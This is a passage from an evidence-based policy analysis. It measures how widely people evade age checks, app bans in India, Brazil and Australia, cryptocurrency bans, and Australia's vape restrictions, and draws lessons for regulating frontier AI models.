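VPNs matter less for children than the public debate suggests. About a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom in March 2026 that they had used one in the past six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. In a separate survey, 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had got past one of the stricter age checks, such as a face scan, in the past year.

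BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026 and reported much larger numbers. It found that 39% had got around an age check at some point, and 53% had deliberately picked a website, app or game with no check or an easy one. Most of these children were getting past the old kind of check. The most common method was giving a false date of birth, and many were trying to reach games, chat apps or social media. About 10% of all children had got past a check by changing their apparent location. Most of the children were given the survey by a parent, so some may not have admitted to getting around checks.

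Age checks can also be too weak to have any effect. In May 2025, 12% of British 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three biggest dating apps. In December, after the apps had introduced age checks, 12% still did. The samples were small (193 and 118 teenagers), but effective checks should have produced a visible drop.

### What a state can do about VPNs

A government can require websites to stop people from using VPNs to get around its restrictions. Britain plans to bar under-16s from some social media from spring 2027. According to Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements*, platforms will have to detect and prevent underage users' attempts to get around the checks. A platform can often tell that a visitor is using a VPN, but it may not be able to tell where the visitor is. It then has to turn away VPN users or check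 the age of all of them, including people abroad whom British law doesn't cover. Australia faces a similar problem. Brown and colleagues cite a study in which Australian teenagers reported using VPNs to evade the country's social media limits.

Another option is to move the check to the phone or computer. In its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), Ofcom accepts that no single method can prevent all circumvention and calls for further protection in app stores, operating systems and devices. In Brown and colleagues' version, a device verifies its owner's age once, during setup, and passes the result to any adult site the owner visits. A VPN wouldn't get around this check, because it changes the user's apparent location but not the device. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, supports this approach, which would spare its sites from running their own checks. Device checks would have no effect on sites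 that ignored the signal, and such sites account for most of the American leakage not caused by VPNs.

The most drastic option is to block VPNs, as China began to do soon after it blocked Instagram. A VPN encrypts traffic between the user and the VPN company's server, so the internet provider can see the connection to that server but not which sites the user visits. To block VPNs, the state has to keep a list of their servers and block each one, or have internet providers examine everybody's traffic for patterns typical of a VPN. Both methods would also block the VPNs that companies provide for staff who work from home, unless the state licensed those VPNs and kept track of who used them.

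Many of the people affected would be using VPNs for reasons unrelated to pornography. Ofcom's newer figures show that Britain had 1.2 million daily VPN users before the checks and has 2.2 million now, so even if everyone who started later is evading the checks, more than half of today's users already had a VPN. Children most often told BMG Research that they used VPNs to keep their online activity private. Of those who used one, 81% felt safer with it, and 22% had a parent's help setting it up.

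This supports the third premise of the argument about AI, that a state can't close the ways around a restriction without unacceptable consequences. Closing all of them would mean watching everyone's connections and tying everyone's browsing to a proven identity. Critics already object to the current age checks for these reasons. Techdirt's *10 (Not So) Hidden Dangers of Age Verification* calls age-verification systems surveillance systems at their core and points to people who need anonymity, such as victims of domestic abuse hiding from their abusers and journalists protecting sources.

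The objection is strongest against blocking VPNs and much weaker against a one-time check on a device. Some British pornography sites already use an outside company that checks visitors' ages and tells the site only whether each visitor passed. People still have to trust that company, and in Ofcom's survey 71% of those who had given up pornography because of the checks did not.

A government may not need to block every way around a restriction. The Online Safety Act requires sites to ensure that children are "not normally able" to encounter pornography, a standard a site can meet even if a determined 16-year-old gets in with a VPN. If the aim is to keep most children from coming across pornography by accident or on a whim, the rule can succeed even though some get past it, because small obstacles deter many people who could overcome them. Ofcom concludes from the evidence so far that good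 age checks work on the sites that have them, but not yet across the sector as a whole. The obvious next step is to act against the sites without checks and the search results that lead to them, which requires no surveillance of ordinary users.

Frontier AI is in some ways easier to regulate than pornography. Only a few companies make the best models, whereas Ofcom has to deal with about 20,000 sites. People do use VPNs to reach chatbots that their country restricts, but a chatbot company can ask for an account and a payment card, which free video sites mostly don't. A rule on hosted models might therefore lose fewer users to sellers who ignore it. But a government whose rule depends on companies abroad could still face the problem American states had, where the two big sites that ignored the state laws kept their visitors and gained more.

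## App bans and switching to other apps

A social media app becomes much less useful once a user's friends, customers or followers have left, whereas a pornography site is about as useful to a visitor however many other people use it. Economists call this dependence on other users a network effect, and it can either support or undermine a ban. If most people leave the app at once, even those who could easily evade the ban have little reason to, but if most people stay, anyone who obeys loses touch with their friends.

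India, Brazil and Australia have all restricted access to popular apps since 2020. The bans in India and Brazil covered everybody and ended most use of the apps. Australia's covers only children, and most of the teenagers it applies to have kept using the apps much as before.

### How a network unravels

In the earlier example of ten million users, evasion cost $12 a month and was worthwhile for 55% of them. Now suppose the product is a free social app whose value to each user falls in proportion to the share of users who leave. Someone who would get $30 of value with everyone there gets $15 when half have left.

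When the ban starts, 55% of users think the app is worth the $12 it costs to evade the ban. Soon 45% of the people they knew there have left, so the app is worth to them only 55% of what it was. Evasion is now worthwhile only for those who originally valued the app at about $22 or more, roughly a third of users. With two-thirds gone, the share who find it worth staying falls to 17%, then 3%, then almost zero.

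A small change in the cost of evading a ban can determine whether an app keeps its users. If evasion cost $7 a month, the app would end up with about half of its old users, and at $8 it would lose them all. Without the network effect, the extra dollar would only reduce the share who stay from 70% to 67%.

Real apps don't lose their users in such a simple pattern. People also watch videos by strangers, and a close group of friends can agree to stay together. But the example shows how a ban can work even though it is easy to evade.

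### India and TikTok

India blocked TikTok, a Chinese-owned short-video app, in June 2020, soon after a deadly border clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers. The order covered dozens of Chinese apps, which the government accused of mishandling Indians' data. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their Indian app stores, and TikTok stopped serving the country, so creators and viewers lost it at the same time.

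TikTok's Indian users also had other apps to switch to. Within weeks Instagram launched Reels, a short-video feature, in India, and YouTube began testing a similar one called Shorts that September. Both were free, and many Indians already had the apps. A viewer who got around the ban would have found few new videos by Indian creators and few friends to share them with. This is probably why the ban held for years. It is less clear how much TikTok viewing moved to Instagram and YouTube and how much stopped.

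Nepal later blocked TikTok too, and its users also moved to Reels and Shorts. But *Regulating Social Media* (2025), a survey study of the ban, found that no single app replaced TikTok's reach. It describes small businesses and new artists who had relied on TikTok to find an audience and had little time to prepare. Some creators posted less afterwards. Reels and Shorts may be worse substitutes for creators, who have to rebuild their followings, than for viewers, who can switch apps quickly.

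### Brazil and X

On 30 August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered phone and internet companies to block X, formerly Twitter, nationwide. X had refused to remove accounts that the court accused of spreading misinformation, and had closed its Brazilian office on 17 August. The block would last until X obeyed the court, paid its fines and named a legal representative. Moraes also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day (nearly $9,000) for anyone who used a VPN or a similar method to stay on X, according to the opinion of another justice, Zanin (2024). All five judges on the panel upheld the order, according to Fortune (2024). Moraes dropped a further demand that Apple and Google remove apps from their stores.

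Estimates of how many people lost access to X in Brazil range from 21.5 million, in JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024), to about 40 million, in *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (Ventura, Barrie and colleagues, 2026). The second source is the most detailed study of what users did next. Its research team includes Roberts, who developed the idea of friction in Chinese censorship.

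Demand for VPNs rose by 1,600% after the order, according to Reason (2024), an American libertarian magazine. As in Britain, a rise in VPN use doesn't measure leakage. Ventura and colleagues instead studied posts from June to December 2024 by 7,471 users who often shared political news, and estimated each user's politics from the news sites they linked to.

In *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, daily posts by the users studied fell from about 37,000 to about 11,000 during Brazil's block of X. If posting would otherwise have stayed level, leakage, the share of posting that continued during the block, was about 30%. About a third of the users posted nothing. The other two-thirds posted at least once, though some may have done so without a VPN, because X let Brazilians back in for two days during the block.

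These were unusually committed users, and ordinary Brazilians probably gave up more readily. Latinoamérica21, a Latin American commentary site, put Portuguese-language traffic on X at about 20% of its peak. Some of that traffic came from Brazilians abroad, who were not affected by the block.

Right-leaning users were much more likely to stay on X. Relative to each group's June level, their posting was 5.8 times as high as left-leaning users'. Both groups faced the same fine and the same effort of using a VPN, so neither easily explains the gap. Ventura and colleagues suggest that evading the block let the court's opponents show defiance, while obeying it showed respect for the court. They also suggest that users whose political allies had left found less worth reading on X, while those whose allies had stayed still had an audience. The gap began to open in mid-August, before the block, so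 the political quarrel must account for part of it.

Ventura and colleagues argue that the effect lasted after the block ended, but their evidence is mixed. About 9% of the users did not return during the months studied. Right-leaning users' share of likes rose from about 73% to 90% during the block, then settled near 80%. But the political slant of the news people shared moved sharply to the right and then returned almost to where it started.

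Many of those who left went to Bluesky, an app that works much as Twitter did. *A Blue Start* (2025), an analysis of Bluesky's data, found a spike in new accounts and new follows when Brazil banned X. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) found little sign of mass migration to the app overall, but treats the Brazilians as an exception. About 85% of the people who joined after 30 August were from Brazil, according to a press article reposted on the blog plawiuk (2024). Brazilians who moved were joined by other Brazilians, which matters a lot on an app where most of the content is other people's posts.

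The block ended because X gave in. It named a representative, blocked nine accounts and paid about $5.2 million in fines, according to JURIST and Sahmkow's *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X* (2024). A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024) reports that the fines included 10 million reais for letting users back in. On 8 October Moraes ordered the unblocking, which was expected to take effect within a day, according to Agência Brasil's *Justice Moraes orders unblocking of social network X in Brazil* (2024). X had a large market to lose, and its own interest in returning seems to have mattered more than its users' frustration.

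Users don't always leave an app when their country bans it. Nigeria banned Twitter in June 2021, and users soon got round the ban with VPNs. *How Language, Culture, and Geography shape Online Dialogue* (2024), a study of the Indian Twitter rival Koo, attributes this to popular resistance. Few people outside the president's supporters backed the ban. Koo signed up many Nigerians but then lost over 90% of its monthly users there, because the people those users wanted to talk to were still on Twitter. Nigeria lifted the ban in January 2022 after reaching an agreement with Twitter.

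### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The regulator is mainly concerned with ten apps, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Platforms can face fines of up to A$49.5 million, and Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports a government plan to double that. Children and parents face no penalty.

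The platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and over 300,000 more by March 2026, according to company figures in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), by the regulator eSafety. Meta now says it removed more than 1.5 million accounts from Facebook and Instagram in the first year, according to Smalley's *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16* (2026). A child may have had several accounts, some long abandoned, so the totals don't show how many children lost access.

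Surveys give a better idea. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the rule to three months after it. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed older teenagers at about the same time. In July, researchers from two Australian universities surveyed 136 teenagers, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026).

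| Survey | Ages | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, asking parents | 8–15 | January–February | Children with accounts fell from 49.7% to 31.3% |
| eSafety, asking children | 10–15 | March–April | Children with accounts fell from 52.4% to 42.1% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | 14–15 | March–April | 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week |
| Australian universities | 14–15 | July | 77% had kept or created an account |

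The parents' answers probably overstate the fall. By March, a third of the parents whose children used social media didn't know about it, up from just under a quarter before the rule. The children's own answers show that losing an account often made little difference. The share who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Many apps let people watch without logging in.

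Bursztyn and colleagues compared the 14- and 15-year-olds with Australians aged 16 to 18, of whom 87.1% had used a banned platform in the past week. If the younger group would have had the same rate without the ban, about 27% were complying and leakage was 73%. Because teenagers might hide their use, the researchers also asked the question in a way that revealed only the group's rate, and the result was almost the same. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), the updated version of the paper, reports that compliance fell to about 5% two months later.

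Much of the continued use took no effort. Half of the children who still had accounts told eSafety that the platform hadn't yet asked their age. Of the same children, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, 18% had passed an age check that got their age wrong, and only 7% had used a VPN. Some platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed. By December eSafety was still investigating several of the largest companies.

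Better checks would therefore close many accounts. Whether the children would then stay away may depend on their friends. Of the 14- and 15-year-olds who thought none of their five closest friends still used the banned apps, 15% used them, compared with 86% of those who thought all five did. Teenagers tend to choose friends like themselves, so this doesn't prove that friends cause the difference.

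Bursztyn and colleagues also asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to obey the rule before they did. The average answer was 68%, but the teenagers believed that only about 30% were obeying. Among those already complying, 42% said they would stop if only a third of their peers complied. That would cut compliance from 27% to about 15%, the only level at which the answers implied it would hold steady. Compliance later fell further than this prediction, to 5%. It would also help if complying made teenagers more popular, but 44% thought it made them less popular and only 5% thought it made them more so.

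Answers to hypothetical questions are a weak basis for an exact tipping point. Bursztyn also runs a company that makes digital wellness tools, and the paper favours combining a ban with other measures, such as caps on screen time, that the company might sell products for. The drop in compliance is harder to dismiss because it is based on what teenagers reported doing.

The younger children showed small signs of the opposite trend. In eSafety's survey, the share who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. A child who turns 13 without ever having had an account may miss it as little as the Beijing students missed foreign newspapers. But an age limit makes that harder, because children in the same class can be on either side of it. In Bursztyn and colleagues' survey, the 15-year-olds reported that, on average,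 nearly four in ten of their classmates were 16 or older and free to post.

### Why the results differed

| | India | Brazil | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost access | Everyone | Everyone | Under-16s |
| Who had to carry out the ban | App stores, TikTok | Phone and internet companies | The platforms themselves |
| Closest replacements | Reels, Shorts | Bluesky, Threads | Messaging apps, games |
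| What happened | Ban held for years | Politically active users posted about 70% less | Most 14- and 15-year-olds carried on |

The Indian and Brazilian bans removed nearly all users at once. Brazilians could stay on X with a cheap VPN, but many of the people they wanted to reach had left. The fine must have deterred some people too, so network effects don't fully explain why users left. In Australia, parents, older friends, celebrities and most of the children stayed, so network effects gave teenagers a reason to keep their accounts.

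The Brazilian court gave its order to phone and internet companies, which had little to gain from X. Australia relies on the platforms to find and remove their own users, and a platform that checks more strictly than its rivals risks losing teenagers to them. Governments can go further and search for evaders. After Myanmar's military blocked Twitter in 2021, police there checked phones at random and could arrest people who had a VPN, according to the article on plawiuk. Millions of people kept posting despite this.

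People in India and Brazil had close substitutes for the banned apps. Australian children had worse ones, because the rule covered all the main social apps at once. More of them used Pinterest and BeReal, which the rule didn't cover, and the share who used messaging apps every day rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. But they felt that they used social media as often as before, so most of this increase seems to have added to their existing use rather than replaced it. eSafety can't yet tell whether the rule caused the increase.

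### When the new product has the same hazard

When a ban leads people to switch products, it improves safety only if the new product lacks the hazard. India's TikTok ban met this condition. The government objected to Chinese companies holding Indians' data, and users wanted short videos, which Instagram Reels could supply without a Chinese owner. If the government had been worried about children watching short videos all night, moving them to Reels would have achieved nothing.

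Users of frontier AI often want the same capabilities that a safety rule is meant to limit. A programmer may want a model that can find subtle faults in a hospital's software, and a criminal could use the same skill to break in. A replacement that satisfies the programmer will therefore bring back much of the danger. The rule is more effective if people settle for a weaker model that can't do the dangerous task, or for an equally good one whose provider blocks dangerous requests. Many people who use a chatbot for emails and homework might accept either.

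Chatbots also have much weaker network effects than social media. Colleagues may share a tool, and companies build software around a particular model, but most people use a chatbot alone, and it works just as well if their friends stop using it. Network effects helped empty X when Brazil banned it, but they would do little to help a ban on a popular chatbot. On the other hand, teenagers could give up a chatbot without losing touch with anyone.

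## Cryptocurrency bans and gray-market imports

A banned app can collapse because its users lose touch with one another, but a game console or vape works just as well if nobody else in the country has one. A ban on such products therefore has to stop the suppliers, who can often move abroad, use another payment channel, or keep selling secretly from the same shop.

### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or government runs. Miners around the world compete to process its payments on their computers and earn new coins for doing so. The machines use a great deal of electricity but can run almost anywhere. In 2021 China, which had been the biggest mining country, banned mining and all cryptocurrency trading. The government cited financial stability and energy conservation, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

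The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates each country's share of the Bitcoin network's computing power. The first two rows below are from Rauchs (2021), *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, and the last two are from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). China banned mining in June 2021.

| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
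|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's reported share was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3% in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anybody could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. They get miners' locations from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards, and a miner who uses a VPN or a similar service appears to be somewhere else. The researchers think many Chinese miners never stopped. They probably hid behind foreign connections during the crackdown, then switched to local ones, which are faster and so slightly more profitable, once they felt safer.

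The same weakness affects the other figures. Germany and Ireland together had about 5% of the world's mining on the Cambridge map, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either country. The pools in the first data set also covered only about 37% of the network. Still, China's share probably fell by about half between April 2021 and January 2022. Some of this drop might have happened anyway, because the share had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points in the year and a half before the ban.

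The Bitcoin network's total computing power hit its low point on 27 June 2021 and had almost fully recovered by the end of the year. Miners in the United States gained the most. Kazakhstan gained too, but then had repeated power cuts, raised taxes on miners and began to crack down on unregistered ones. Moving the machines abroad helped China save electricity, if that was its aim, but did little for the climate. The Cambridge researchers cite a study suggesting that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse.

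Some of the trade has since come back. China had 14% of world mining at the end of October 2025, the third-largest share, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025). The miners were using cheap power and spare data-centre space in provinces such as Xinjiang, so the owners of both presumably profited, as did the makers of mining machines. The manufacturer Canaan earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. The network has grown several times over since 2021, so 14% of it may well be more computing power than China had before the ban.

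The ban mostly inconvenienced miners. Many split their machines among small, scattered sites and used electricity from outside the public grid, which made them harder to find. Trading is harder to track than mining because a person can buy coins from a private dealer or through a foreign exchange without running machines that use much electricity. Some people in China have clearly kept trading, but no count of them is as good as the mining estimates, which are themselves rough.

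### Person-to-person trade in Nigeria

On 5 February 2021, Nigeria's central bank ordered banks and other financial firms to stop dealing with cryptocurrency exchanges, the companies that swap ordinary money for coins. Users and exchanges turned to person-to-person trade and vouchers, according to *CBN lifts ban on crypto banking transactions*, by the Nigerian law firm AELEX.

In a typical person-to-person trade, a buyer finds a seller through an app and sends naira, the Nigerian currency, from their personal bank account to the seller's. The app holds the seller's coins until the seller confirms the payment, then releases them to the buyer. The bank sees only a transfer between two private people. Dealers can profit from the gap between their buying and selling prices, while buyers accept more effort and some risk that a stranger will cheat them.

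On 22 December 2023 the central bank reversed the order and let banks open accounts for exchanges. Mariblock's *Nigeria authorizes banks to open accounts for crypto companies* lists the bank's three reasons: current global trends, an updated international standard against money laundering, and a 2022 change to Nigeria's money-laundering law. Evasion of the order was not among them. But in Central Bank of Nigeria's *Key Milestones*, a later account of its work, the bank refers to the growing influence of cryptocurrencies and their possible effect on monetary stability, which suggests that the order had not stopped the trade.

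The reversal was only partial, since banks still may not hold or trade coins for themselves, according to PwC's *The Central Bank of Nigeria's (CBN) Guidelines on Operations of Bank Accounts*. But it did give the authorities a better view of the trade, because the money had moved through thousands of personal bank accounts while exchanges had none. Those transfers were hard to count, so it is hard to say whether fewer Nigerians used cryptocurrency during the ban.

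### Game consoles in China and satellite equipment in Iran

In 2000 China banned the sale of game consoles because of worries about their effect on young people. Shops kept selling imported consoles fairly openly. Buyers got no warranty or official support, and the importers and shopkeepers took the profit.

Many more people switched to games on computers, often in internet cafés, and later on phones. These games were legal, and Chinese companies became some of the largest game publishers in the world. The government lifted the console ban in stages up to 2015. The ban had probably kept console use low but done little about the worry that prompted it. In 2021 the state limited under-18s to about three hours of online games a week.

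Iran banned satellite dishes in the 1990s to keep out foreign television. Police have raided homes and taken dishes off roofs ever since, and owners have bought new ones from smugglers and installers. Dishes remain common enough that Iranian officials have admitted the ban doesn't work. A broadcaster sends the same signal to everyone within the satellite's range, so a viewer with a dish and a receiver needs no account and leaves no record abroad.

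More recently, Iranians have smuggled in terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the US company SpaceX. These cost far more than a dish, and users risk prison. A smuggled dish gives a viewer nearly everything they need, but a terminal also needs an active account, so Iranians can use one only as long as SpaceX is willing to keep serving them, which it has been.

### Vapes in Australia

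Australia's limits on vapes are much closer to a safety rule on AI. The government restricted vapes to protect people's health, especially to stop teenagers from taking up nicotine. It left a narrow legal route for smokers who want to quit. New Zealand lets ordinary shops sell vapes.

Australia banned imports of disposable vapes from January 2024 and extended the ban in March, according to Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. Since July 2024, only pharmacies may sell vapes, with or without nicotine. Adults no longer need a prescription for weaker vapes, but they must talk to a pharmacist, can buy only a month's supply, and are limited to tobacco, mint or menthol flavors, according to *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026), an article on Clearing the Air, a site that campaigns for vaping.

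The *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025), from the official who coordinates action on the illicit trade, estimates that 95.7% of the vape market is illegal and that users spend A$1.6 billion a year on it. In March 2025, researchers surveyed 4,000 people who use nicotine. They counted a vape as illegal if it was disposable, had a forbidden flavour, or came from anywhere but a pharmacy.

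Other sources also show that the legal route is tiny. *Australia* (2026), by the French campaign group National Committee Against Smoking, cites a national survey from later that year in which 2.5% of vapers had bought from a pharmacy and 4.8% from an online pharmacy. Pharmacists reported 14,160 supplies without a prescription in May 2026, according to the medicines regulator (TGA, 2026). If each was one person's supply for the month, that would cover fewer than 2% of Australians who vape every day, though the number of supplies had risen by almost 80% in a year.

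Most of the trade was outside the rules before the 2024 law, so the figure of 95.7% does not measure the law's effect. In 2022–23, when nicotine vapes already required a prescription, only 13% of vapers had obtained theirs with one, according to Drug Trends, an Australian research programme. Shops could legally sell nicotine-free vapes at that time, and some importers mislabelled the ones that contained nicotine.

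A year after the new law, Generation Vape (2025), a research project led by a cancer charity, found that tobacconists and vape shops were still key sources of vapes for teenagers. Some of their stock may have predated the ban. The ITEC Commissioner says sellers stockpiled vapes ahead of the law and expects the effects to last a couple of years or more.

### Who profits from illegal vapes, and why people buy them

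Organised crime takes much of the profit from the wider trade in illegal nicotine, most of which is tobacco. According to Clearing the Air, Australia's criminal intelligence agency told a Senate inquiry that competition for this market had been linked to more than 200 firebombings and at least three deaths. In 2024–25 the authorities issued A$27.6 million in fines, about 0.5% of the combined value of illegal vape sales (A$1.6 billion) and illegal tobacco sales (at least A$4.1 billion).

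Customs officers and regulators seized 7.5 million vaping products that year, 14 for every vape imported legally. The shops stayed stocked, though seizures on this scale must cost the smugglers money. *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, a report by opposition politicians on the Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, quotes the Border Force as saying it "can't seize this problem away", referring to illegal tobacco.

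Illegal cigarettes sell because they are cheap. A typical legal pack of 20 costs about A$43, of which A$31 is tobacco tax, while an illegal one costs A$10 to A$15, according to the public health researcher Chapman (2026). The ITEC Commissioner does not think price drives the vape trade, because the legal and illegal products are too different to compare. Illegal vapes come in sweet and fruit flavours, can be bought without talking to a pharmacist, and are sold next to the cigarettes. Buyers have no assurance about what is in them, and some people have overdosed on ones that contained nitazenes, which are very strong synthetic opioids.

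The legal vape therefore often has the higher effective price, regardless of its listed price. The government intended this, since flavours that please adult smokers also attract 15-year-olds. This complicates proposals, such as Gomes's, to pair an AI restriction with a licensed alternative. People will move to the licensed service if it does most of what they want. If regulators have removed the features users were after, few may switch, just as only 5% go to the pharmacy for vapes.

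### Whether vaping fell

The 95.7% illegal share doesn't measure how many people vape. It would be just as high if nine in ten vapers quit and the rest kept buying from tobacconists. The best evidence on the number of users is the National Drug Strategy Household Survey, which surveyed over 17,500 people aged 14 and over in the second half of 2025. The table uses figures from *Daily smoking rates have fallen over the past 20 years* by AIHW, the government institute that runs the survey, except for the second row, which is from the Australian Department of Health's *Australia's smoking rates declining*.

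| | 2022–23 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vape daily, aged 14 and over | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Vape at all, aged 14 and over | 7% | 6% |
| Vape daily, aged 18–24 | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Vape less than daily, aged 18–24 | 11.3% | 5.8% |
| Smoke daily, aged 14 and over | 8.3% | 5.6% |

Occasional vaping among young adults halved, while daily vaping hardly changed. This is to be expected when a rule adds small obstacles, which put off the people who care least. Those who remain are more dependent. Among vapers aged 15 to 24, the share who say they can't stop rose from 31.8% to 45%, according to *90% of young people have never smoked* (2026) by Quit, an organisation that helps smokers give up. Some of this rise must come from casual users leaving the group.

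The leakage estimate depends on how many people would have vaped without the 2024 rules. About 93% of vapers buy outside the legal route. If the vaping rate would have stayed at 7%, leakage is about 80%. But daily vaping had risen from 0.5% in 2016 to 3.5% in 2022–23, so vaping might well have kept climbing. If it would have reached 9% by 2025, leakage is about 62%. Under either assumption, most of the use continued, but a good deal did not.

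Results were better among teenagers, the law's main focus. Generation Vape's *Turning the Tide on NSW Teen Vaping* (2026) surveyed about 700 people aged 14 to 17 in New South Wales every six months. The share who had never vaped rose from 71.4% in April 2024, just before the law, to 79.9% in October 2025. The share who had vaped at least 100 times fell from 6.4% to 2.6%.

Yet vapes were not much harder to get. Among teenagers who had taken more than a few puffs, 84% said before the law that it was at least quite easy to get one, and 85% said so afterwards, though fewer called it "very easy". Something other than access must explain a lot of the fall. The state ran school lessons and advertising campaigns against vaping at the same time, and the share of teenagers who thought vaping was common at their age fell from 61% to 48%. The surveys can't separate the effect of the law from that of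 the campaigns. The law may have helped by making vapes seem less normal, even where shops still sold them.

Critics had warned that young people would go back to cigarettes. In July 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan announced that smoking had risen among young Australians since the ban, according to emails released by the Australian Department of Health (2025). But in the larger national survey, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who had never smoked rose from 83.4% to 90%. The University of Sydney's *New data shows just 5.6 percent of Australians now smoke daily* (2026) notes some limits to that survey, including a new company collecting the data and a response rate that has not yet been published.

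Wastewater data are less encouraging. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (2026) uses traces in wastewater to estimate nicotine use. It estimates that total consumption was almost 40% higher in 2025 than in 2017, while the population grew by 14%, and that the illegal share rose from 12% to 80%. These figures include cigarettes, pouches and nicotine gum as well as vapes, and the rise began years before the 2024 law. A separate study, reported in the University of Queensland's *Wastewater samples reveal soaring illicit tobacco trends* (2026), found that the share of nicotine from vaping and other non-tobacco products rose from 5.4% to 26.3% over seven years.

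Survey respondents can lie about breaking the law, which doesn't affect wastewater measurements, but wastewater doesn't show how many people used the nicotine. Both sets of figures could be right if fewer Australians use nicotine and those who do use more of it, perhaps because illegal cigarettes are so cheap. The number of users matters more for a rule meant to stop teenagers from starting. The evidence would look much worse if the aim had been to cut total nicotine use or to deprive criminals of income.

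Opponents of the law also cite the illegal trade. A Senate committee with a Liberal-led majority concluded in 2026 that pharmacy-only sales had pushed people to the black market, and recommended rules like New Zealand's. Labor and Greens senators opposed this, and the report doesn't bind the government. In the national survey, 75.1% of respondents supported keeping sales in pharmacies.

### Bans that held

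The cases so far are a poor sample of restrictions in general, because failed bans get more attention than successful ones. A smuggling ring or a firebombed shop makes the news, and a failed policy attracts researchers and a parliamentary inquiry. When a ban works, shops stop selling the product, most people forget about it, and nobody has much reason to run a survey.

Uneven coverage can make bans seem to fail much more often than they do. For example, if 80 of 100 bans hold and 20 fail, and writers cover half of the failures and one in 20 of the successes, they will produce ten articles about failed bans and four about successful ones. A reader would conclude that about 70% of bans fail, when the true figure is 20%. The real proportions are unknown, and some failures also go unnoticed, such as an old law that everyone breaks and no one enforces.

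Australia's 1991 ban on snus, a moist tobacco that users place under the lip, appears to have succeeded. In 2025, just 0.8% of Australians aged 14 and over had used it in the past year, according to the National Committee Against Smoking. Snus is small, cheap to post and sold openly in Sweden, so smuggling it would be no harder than smuggling vapes.

There are two reasons for caution. First, few Australians had used snus before the ban, so the government did not take it away from a large group of regular users, and smokers could still buy cigarettes. Second, the figure among 18- to 24-year-olds was 3.8%, which is not negligible. Some of them may have become interested in snus through nicotine pouches, a similar product without tobacco, which 8.4% of that age group had used. The government tightened the rules on pouches in July 2026, while use was still low.

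India's TikTok ban has also held, even though users there were very keen on the app. It differs from the snus ban in almost every other way, but both left people with a substitute that met roughly the same need. The vape law, by contrast, left young vapers with a product they didn't want. Two examples can't establish a rule, but they fit the earlier point that a good substitute makes a restriction easier to enforce.

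### What goods and online services have in common

People deciding whether to buy a restricted good or use a restricted online service consider how much money and trouble it takes, and casual customers tend to give up first. In both cases, sellers who ignore the rule gain customers from those who obey it. The two cases differ mostly in how the product reaches the customer and who has to keep supplying it.

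| Product | What has to get in | How often | Who abroad can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vape | A small device | Every few days or weeks | Nobody, once the user has it |
| Game console | A bulky box | Once | Nobody, for offline games |
| Satellite dish | A dish and a receiver | Once | Nobody, without affecting other viewers |
| Starlink terminal | A terminal | Once, then constant service | SpaceX |
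| Hosted AI model | Requests and answers | At every use | The provider |
| Open-weight AI model | A file | Once | Nobody |

Customs officers can search for goods at the border, and bulky goods, such as a shipping container of consoles, are easier to find. But Australia's seizures show that even a record haul can have little effect when the goods are small and numerous. An AI model is a file with no physical bulk. The closest equivalent to customs would be inspecting internet traffic, which would burden everyone else in the same ways as blocking VPNs.

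Another difference is that someone who resells access to a hosted model can serve many customers from a few accounts without keeping stock, while a vape smuggler has to replace each vape sold and needs storage, couriers and usually a shop that inspectors can visit. This should make the illegal service cheaper to run than a smuggling business of the same size, though the whole service stops if the provider closes the accounts.

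That dependence on a live supplier is a regulator's strongest advantage over hosted AI. An AI company can stop serving everyone on the same day, whereas a vape factory can't switch off products it has shipped and usually doesn't know where they end up. The AI company also has a reason to cooperate if it wants to keep selling in the country. Users can't stockpile a hosted model before a ban the way Australian shops stockpiled vapes. The advantage disappears if the company abroad is on the users' side, as SpaceX is in Iran.

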